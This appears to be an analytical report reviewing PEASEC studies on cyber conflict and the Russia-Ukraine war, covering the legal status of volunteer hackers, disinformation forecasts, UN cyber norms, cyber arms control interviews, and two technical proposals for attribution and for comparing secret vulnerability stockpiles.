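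Eleven interviews can show that a problem exists, but they are too few to show how common it is. Students may also be less alert to the problem than the experienced administrators a real force would want. The study is still relevant to the war because it suggests that even a defensive force needs rules about what happens to the knowledge its members gain.

Relying on volunteers raises practical problems as well as ethical ones. In *Safe AND Secure Infrastructures?*, another 2023 study on PEASEC's list that Haunschild worked on, Verena Zimmermann and colleagues held three workshops with 16 safety and security experts. The experts compared a power cut caused by a snowstorm with one caused by a cyberattack and expected similar consequences. They thought the main difficulty in the storm would be reaching the affected area. After the cyberattack, nobody would know how long the disruption would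 last or what would fail next, and emergency plans and training were lacking. People who can volunteer for a weekend after a flood may be unable to commit to a cyberattack response that could last for weeks, with no known end date.

A Bond University (2025) report on volunteer cyber forces also lists abuse, danger to individual members and harm to the private sector's capacity among the drawbacks. The private sector could lose capacity because most people with the necessary skills already have jobs protecting networks, and their employers need them during a large attack.

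### The legal position of civilian hackers

International humanitarian law, which regulates conduct in war, divides the population of a warring state into combatants and civilians. Combatants are mostly members of the armed forces. They have the right to take part in hostilities and to attack enemy soldiers and other military objectives, as the Ukrainian human rights organisation Truth Hounds explains. Civilians have no such right, and in return the enemy may not attack them except while they take a direct part in hostilities.

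Reinhold and Reuter ask how far an enemy might regard civilian hackers as combatants, but do not answer the question. A civilian who joins in the fighting can become a lawful target without becoming a combatant. The enemy may then attack them and, after capture, try them for acts a soldier could lawfully commit, because they have no right to a soldier's immunity or to prisoner-of-war status.

To decide whether hacking counts as direct participation in hostilities, lawyers generally consider whether the act is likely to harm the enemy's military operations or cause death, injury or destruction, whether it would do so directly, and whether it is meant to help one side against the other. Copying the locations of drones and giving them to a brigade about to attack, as KillNet allegedly did, would very probably qualify, while flooding a cinema's website with traffic hardly would. Lending the IT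 Army a cloud account is harder to classify, since the owner may not know what the organisers will use it for.

A similar dispute exists over volunteers who operate electronic warfare equipment. Truth Hounds discuss the argument, made in one article, that using this equipment puts volunteers on a level with military personnel and that, as civilians, they have no right to use it. Jamming a drone over a battlefield has a much clearer military effect than most DDoS attacks, so a ruling on volunteers who jam drones would not settle the legal position of volunteer hackers.

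Reinhold and Reuter worry about participants who are far from the war. Vu and colleagues mention a Czech university where hundreds of users joined DDoS attacks on Russia for a week after the invasion. These users faced little physical danger, but pro-Russian hackers could realistically have retaliated against the university or other Czech networks. Reinhold and Reuter fear such exchanges, in which groups on both sides attack each other across borders and damage civilian systems in the process.

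A government could remove some of the uncertainty by enlisting its volunteers in the armed forces, which would make them combatants but also make the state responsible for what they did. Bond University distinguishes a state's responsibility for its volunteers from the volunteers' own legal status, and a government may be tempted to leave both vague. The IT Army's status is vague enough to suit such a government. The Center for Security Studies calls it "neither civilian nor military" and "neither lawful nor unlawful".

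Reinhold and Reuter propose that governments examine whether they could set up contact points or other channels to hacker groups for use in a conflict. A government could use such a channel to tell volunteers to stop after it agrees to a ceasefire, or to try to reach whoever was behind an attack on a hospital network.

The proposed channel would work best with groups that a government can already reach, where it is least needed. Kyiv, for example, can already contact the IT Army's organisers because it helped create the force. Anonymous has no leadership that could receive a message or make its followers obey. Criminal groups have good reason not to give any government a reliable way to find them. A government may not want the channel either, because regular contact makes it harder to deny that it controls the group. Reinhold and Reuter do not discuss these objections. The proposal looks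 worthwhile for groups that a state has called up, and it fits Reinhold and Reuter's wider argument that states have a duty to restrain harmful activity from their territory.

### The forecast of more disinformation

Disinformation is false or misleading information spread deliberately, while misinformation is false whatever the intent. Reinhold and Reuter predicted in 2023 that Russia, facing international isolation, would intensify its covert campaign against democracies. They expected it to combine disinformation with what they call digital disruption, keeping both below the threshold of open conflict. The aims would be to discredit open societies, present Russia as the victim and tie its allies more closely to it. Such a campaign is easier to keep covert because operations are hard to attribute and attackers can make them look like someone else's work.

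They do not say how much more disinformation they expect, or by when. Without a starting figure, almost any later campaign would seem to confirm the forecast. A rise in detected cases could also mean that more people were looking, as with the Ukrainian incident counts. A proper test would follow the same platforms with the same methods over several years, and measure how much Russia publishes separately from how many people it persuades.

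Reinhold and Reuter argue that Russia does not need to attack well-protected targets to cause disruption, because so many systems are poorly secured and maintained that it can choose among those. They are particularly concerned about rural Germany, where small and medium-sized companies often run critical infrastructure and may lack the money or staff to protect it. They recommend close cooperation with European partners so that countries can quickly warn each other about incidents. The volunteer hackers of 2022 targeted whatever websites they could get into, which showed how little planning such attacks require.

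Ukraine is only a loose comparison. In 2024, Russian groups there moved from publicised attacks towards quiet intelligence gathering, nearly the opposite of disruption for political effect. But Russia is openly fighting Ukraine and wants military information from it. In a country it is not at war with, frightening the public may be more useful than staying hidden, so both trends can exist at the same time.

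PEASEC's list of publications on the war contains one study of false information, *Navigating Misinformation in Voice Messages* (2024) by Katrin Hartwig, Ruslan Sandler and Reuter. It covers recordings that people share in messenger groups. These are harder to check than text because listeners cannot skim them or paste a sentence into a search engine.

Hartwig, Sandler and Reuter collected 35 features from earlier research that might help someone judge how credible a voice message is. Some concern the characters, words or sentences of what the speaker says, and others concern the sound of the recording or the person who made it. They built a program that extracts the features automatically. They also asked 20 laypeople to think aloud while judging how credible voice messages were and which features were clear and convincing. Features that related directly to the content or its creator helped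 the participants most.

The study tests whether people find the indicators understandable and useful, which is a sensible step before building a tool. It does not show that the indicators make people better at spotting false messages, and 20 participants would be too few to detect a small improvement. Its abstract refers to crises in general and does not mention Russia or Ukraine. PEASEC lists "cyberwar" as one of the paper's keywords, which may be why it is on the list.

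The group's other work on the subject is similarly general. In *Cultural Violence and Peace Interventions in Social Media* (2024), a chapter in PEASEC's textbook, Marc-André Kaufhold, Haunschild and Reuter review how people and automated accounts manipulate debate online. One method is astroturfing, in which a few operators use many accounts to fake a popular movement. The countermeasures they discuss include detecting fake news and bots and answering propaganda with counter-narratives. The chapter could be applied to Russian campaigns, but a review of techniques cannot show whether they have grown since 2022 or whom they have convinced.

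## What the war means for cyber norms and arms control

Nine months before the invasion, the UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), with members from 25 countries including Russia and the United States, agreed on a report about how states should behave in cyberspace. The 2021 report contains the main norms that Reinhold and Reuter discuss in their paper on the war. It confirms that existing international law applies in cyberspace and calls on states to protect critical infrastructure. It also affirms due diligence, a state's duty not to knowingly let anyone use its territory for harmful acts against other states. For example, if a criminal gang attacks a hospital abroad, the gang's government should try to stop the attack once it knows about it, even if the government has nothing to do with the gang.

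These norms are voluntary. Reinhold and Reuter object that nobody can enforce them and that states have no common, binding view of how international law works in practice in cyberspace. It is also unclear how far a government has to implement the norms at home, or whether it is liable if it doesn't. Russia had proposed rules for cyberspace at the UN, but Reinhold and Reuter fear that it will disregard cyber norms as well, given its conduct in Ukraine. They now find the 2021 consensus unpromising.

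This is a good reason to doubt Russia's promises but a weaker argument for making the norms binding. Russia broke the ban on invading another country and the rules that protect civilians in war, although both were already binding. A cyber treaty would presumably have been no more effective at restraining it in February 2022. Binding rules might achieve more in peacetime and with other governments, because they would settle what counts as a violation and make sanctions easier to justify.

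### Talks with Russia and China

Reinhold and Reuter expected that it would be difficult to get Russia, or even China, to join talks on global IT security. They placed their hope in a shared interest, since every state, including one that attacks others' computer systems, needs its own to work. But they acknowledged that both countries are decoupling from global networks, supply chains and software, and the more they rely on their own products, the less they lose when everyone else's are insecure.

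The objection is convincing for shared products, such as an operating system used worldwide, but less so for attacks on particular targets. Russian software has flaws too, and Russia would still want foreign hackers to stay out of its power grid.

Getting Russia to attend UN talks on cyber security has proved easier than agreeing on how to run them. In July 2025 a UN working group agreed by consensus to create a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, as Meyer (2026) recounts in *Global Cyber Security*. It replaces a series of temporary groups that included six rounds of the GGE. At its organisational session in March 2026, Iran and Russia asked for changes to the agenda, and the last meeting ended without agreement on the agenda or on who would help lead the talks, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*.

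The first full session of the UN Global Mechanism nevertheless took place in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. It covered threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and help for countries with weaker defences. The Russian association NAMIB reports in *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) that the Russian delegation particularly emphasised legally binding agreements. Smaller thematic groups are due to meet from 7 to 11 December, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA.

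Russia and the two PEASEC researchers want binding rules, though probably not the same ones. PEASEC's review of the arms control literature mentions the concern that authoritarian governments want to keep their patriotic hackers and their control over political content online. Russia also gives up little by calling for a treaty as long as nobody can check who complies. The forum's procedure is another obstacle. The advocacy group Global Partners Digital (2026) warned that progress could be slow and the results weak if members take consensus to mean unanimity.

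### The forecast of hidden access and secret flaws

Russia seems to have prepared few cyber operations for a long war, and Reinhold and Reuter expect other governments to avoid that mistake. Cyber operations depend on access gained in advance, so the researchers forecast that states will place even more backdoors, or hidden means of entry, in valuable foreign systems during peacetime.

A government with purely defensive aims might also plant backdoors in another country's systems. Reinhold and Reuter think that hacking back during an attack achieves little, so a defender who wanted to put pressure on an aggressor would have to break into its systems beforehand. If the other government found a backdoor, it could not know that the purpose was defensive.

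All this gives states more reason to keep vulnerabilities secret instead of reporting them to the manufacturer. The WannaCry malware showed the danger in 2017, when it spread around the world using an exploit stolen from the US National Security Agency. Matthias Schulze and Reinhold analysed the case in 2018 as a prisoner's dilemma. If two states both report the flaws they find, both are safer. But a state that reports flaws while the other stays silent gives up an advantage and gets nothing in return. Without communication or trust, each state therefore keeps the flaws it finds secret, and both remain exposed to attack.

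The forecast is plausible, but it depends on how other governments interpret the war. If they agree with Reinhold and Reuter that Russia mainly planned badly, they have good reason to prepare more. If they agree with Maschmeyer and Dunn Cavelty that the limits of cyber operations are permanent, they may decide the money is better spent on missiles, though they would still want access for espionage.

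### Ten interviews about cyber arms control

Cyber arms control consists of agreements and technical measures that limit what states prepare and do in cyberspace, or make it transparent. Reinhold's dissertation contains an interview study and two technical proposals on the subject, all PEASEC works from 2023. None began as a response to the full-scale war.

For the interview study, Reinhold, Helene Pleil and Reuter first collected obstacles to cyber arms control from earlier research. They then interviewed ten experts from Germany, the United States and Switzerland and sorted their answers by obstacle. The interviews took place in December 2021 and January 2022, just before the invasion, so the experts could not take the war into account, although the published article mentions it.

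The experts largely confirmed the list:

- There is no agreed definition of a cyberweapon. One expert said that no such thing exists, only scripts, exploits and vulnerabilities.
- The same code and knowledge can serve to protect a network or to break into it.
- Inspectors cannot count software as they count missiles, and a state that deletes a program may have a copy elsewhere. Any inspection thorough enough to be convincing would also show the inspectors how the host defends itself.
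- The technology changes quickly, and private companies own most of the infrastructure.
- Governments are still finding out what they can do with cyber operations and do not want to give up an advantage that a rival might keep.

Lack of political will and lack of definitions came up most often in the interviews, and the article calls them particularly central, though it acknowledges that the interviews were not designed to rank obstacles. How often a subject comes up depends partly on the questions, and most interviewees were political scientists, who may be more inclined to see a political problem. The match with earlier research is also weaker evidence than it looks, because some interviewees had written parts of that research.

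Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter conclude that a cyber treaty should regulate behaviour and its results, not technology. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial model, since it defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. A cyber treaty could forbid disabling a hospital's computers, whatever tool the attacker used. Negotiators would no longer have to define a cyberweapon, but they would still need a trusted way to establish who disabled the computers. Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter are fairly optimistic about this because investigators have often attributed attacks reliably in recent years.

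The experts also expected that a devastating cyberattack would make governments more willing to negotiate. The war has not really tested this. The attacks on KA-SAT and Kyivstar were serious, but conventional weapons did far more damage, so a government could reasonably conclude that cyberweapons are not the most urgent weapons to limit.

### Showing that a state took no part in an attack

Even if investigators can usually identify an attacker eventually, a government under attack may have to respond within hours. It may then blame the usual suspect, possibly misled by evidence that someone else planted. Reinhold and Reuter propose a system that would let a wrongly accused state show that its military and intelligence services were probably not involved.

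It would work as follows:

1. The state records every connection between its military or intelligence networks and the outside world. It does this at the gateways, the computers through which all such traffic has to pass.
2. Each record contains the time, the address at the other end, the amount of data and, where possible, the type of application. The gateway does not store the content.
3. The state shortens its own addresses so that they identify a part of its network but not an individual machine.
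4. The system adds a cryptographic signature to each record, which makes later changes detectable. It also stores the rules that determine what the gateways record, in case someone alters those.
5. After an attack, the victim asks for the records from the relevant period. It looks for connections to its own network, or to any computers in other countries that the attacker used on the way.
6. If nothing matches the timing and volume of the attack, the accusation becomes less plausible. A neutral body could do the checking if the victim and the accused both agreed to accept its verdict.

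The records have to go back far enough to cover the time before an attack is detected. Reinhold and Reuter cite the security company Mandiant, which found that attackers remained undetected for an average of 146 days in 2016 and 56 days in 2019. Storage should not be a problem, since the records are short pieces of text and many networks already collect them for security reasons.

However, a guilty state can produce clean records too. It can attack through a connection it does not record, or get a supposedly independent group to carry out the attack. Reinhold and Reuter admit that this has no technical solution. They point out that a state may damage its credibility if investigators later discover the truth, which matters only for a state that has some credibility.

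Suppose the victim thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the accused state is guilty, and that an innocent state would always have clean records. If a guilty state would leave traces nine times out of ten, clean records reduce the probability of guilt to about 9 per cent. If it would leave traces only one time in ten, the probability falls only to about 47 per cent, so the system is least useful against the states that are best at hiding their traces.

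Reinhold and Reuter illustrate the problem with two attacks from before the full-scale war. One is the 2015 attack on the Ukrainian power grid, which they say here affected up to 230,000 people, though they put the figure at 700,000 in their textbook chapter. The other is a failed attempt to sabotage a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, which investigators initially blamed on Iran. The Saudi case is the better example because the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian research institute over the malware in 2020, so Iran may well have been innocent and had an interest in proving it. Reinhold published the basic idea in 2018, and the war played no part in it.

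Either side seems unlikely to use the system in the present war. Russia would have to show its intelligence services' records to an enemy, and even shortened addresses could help Ukraine discover other operations. A clean record would also change little between two countries already at war. The system would be more useful to a third country that wanted to avoid being drawn in, for instance if malware damaged a NATO member's power grid and suspicion fell on the wrong government.

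The system also does little to address attacks by volunteers. Members of the IT Army use their own computers, which the state does not monitor, and Reinhold and Reuter rightly refuse to extend the recording to civilian networks because that would amount to mass surveillance. The Ukrainian military could use the system to show that an attack on a Russian hospital did not come from its networks, but not that nobody in Kyiv had asked volunteers to carry it out, or that the government had met its duty of due diligence by trying to stop them.

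### Comparing secret stockpiles

ExTRUST, the other technical proposal, deals with the vulnerabilities that states keep secret. Reinhold and Reuter developed it with Philipp Kühn, Daniel Günther and Thomas Schneider. They assume that a secret flaw is worth less to a state if a rival also knows it, because the rival has probably protected its own systems and could also exploit the flaw. Both states might then prefer to tell the manufacturer, but neither can find out what the other knows without giving away its own secrets.

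The states first need a common way of describing a flaw. ExTRUST combines the affected product, the general type of error and the name of the faulty function in the program. One of the paper's examples is a flaw in the "copy_msg_element" function of a TP-Link router. A hash function, a standard mathematical procedure, turns each description into a string of fixed length, and the same description always produces the same string.

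Exchanging these strings directly would be unsafe because a state could guess likely descriptions, compute their strings and look for them in the other state's list. The researchers found this weakness in their first prototype, which stored the strings on a blockchain, a shared record that every participant could copy. The final version uses secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a result together without revealing their inputs to each other.

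Suppose that states A and B each hold five secret flaws:

| Held by | Flaws |
|---|---|
| A only | mail server, phone, printer |
| B only | browser, camera, database |
| Both | router, power plant controller |

Each state enters its five strings into the joint calculation, along with two random keys for each string, one meaning "match" and the other "no match". To hide how many flaws they hold, the states can agree on a longer list and fill the gaps with random entries. The calculation sorts all the strings into one encrypted list, with identical strings next to each other, and compares neighbours. It then releases the corresponding keys in random order.

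A and B each recognise their "match" keys for the router and the power plant controller, but the keys are meaningless to anyone else. Neither state learns about the other's three remaining flaws, which in B's case are in a browser, a camera and a database. If they report the two shared flaws and the manufacturers fix them, the number of different secret flaws falls from eight to six, with three still held by each state.

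A state learns from a match only that at least one other participant has the same flaw, unless there are just two participants, in which case it also learns which state that is. The method protects a state's list even if all the others try to manipulate the calculation, but all participants have to take part at the same time. The summary at the front of the dissertation incorrectly describes the comparison as something each state can run on its own, which was true only of the blockchain prototype.

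The calculation looks practical. For five states with up to 500 flaws each, the researchers estimate a running time of 31 minutes, based on a test of similar size. They have not tested whether experts in different countries would describe the same flaw in the same way. If one expert chose a slightly different type of error, the strings would differ and the match would go unnoticed. The researchers accept the risk of missed matches because a false match would be worse. It might persuade a state to reveal a flaw that nobody else had.

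A bigger problem is that ExTRUST cannot ensure that states submit honest lists, even though it ensures that the calculation is correct. A state could leave out its most valuable flaws, or enter ones it has only guessed at to find out whether a rival has them. It also does not have to report anything after a match. In the example, A could quietly protect its own routers and go on using the flaw against a third country. A state at war might not join at all, and if it did, it would have strong reasons to behave like this.

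Even an honest exchange would have prevented little of what happened in Ukraine. DDoS attacks do not need a secret flaw, and the attackers of Ukrtelecom used an employee's credentials. Reinhold and Reuter also note that known flaws are usually enough to get into critical infrastructure. PEASEC lists ExTRUST among the publications below its statement on the invasion, but the paper does not mention the war and addresses a much more general problem.

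The paper mentions that artificial intelligence can speed up the search for vulnerabilities but doesn't examine how this would affect stockpiles. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws that a state could find, and two states search independently. If each finds 10, they will have one in common on average. If better tools let each find 50, they will have 25 in common on average, so the overlap grows from a tenth of each stockpile to half. It would probably be even larger if the states used similar tools. But AI may also find kinds of flaws that nobody could find before, and a larger pool of flaws would reduce the overlap.

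More overlap would give ExTRUST more to find, but manufacturers can use the same tools. If the manufacturer in this example also found 50 of the 100 flaws and fixed them, each state would lose about half its stockpile without any agreement. Flaws that two states both discover are probably the easier ones to find, so the manufacturer is also most likely to discover them. ExTRUST would then be most useful for products whose manufacturers rarely search for flaws but would fix them if someone reported them. It would also have to work quickly, because a flaw could become public while a government spent months deciding whether to disclose it.
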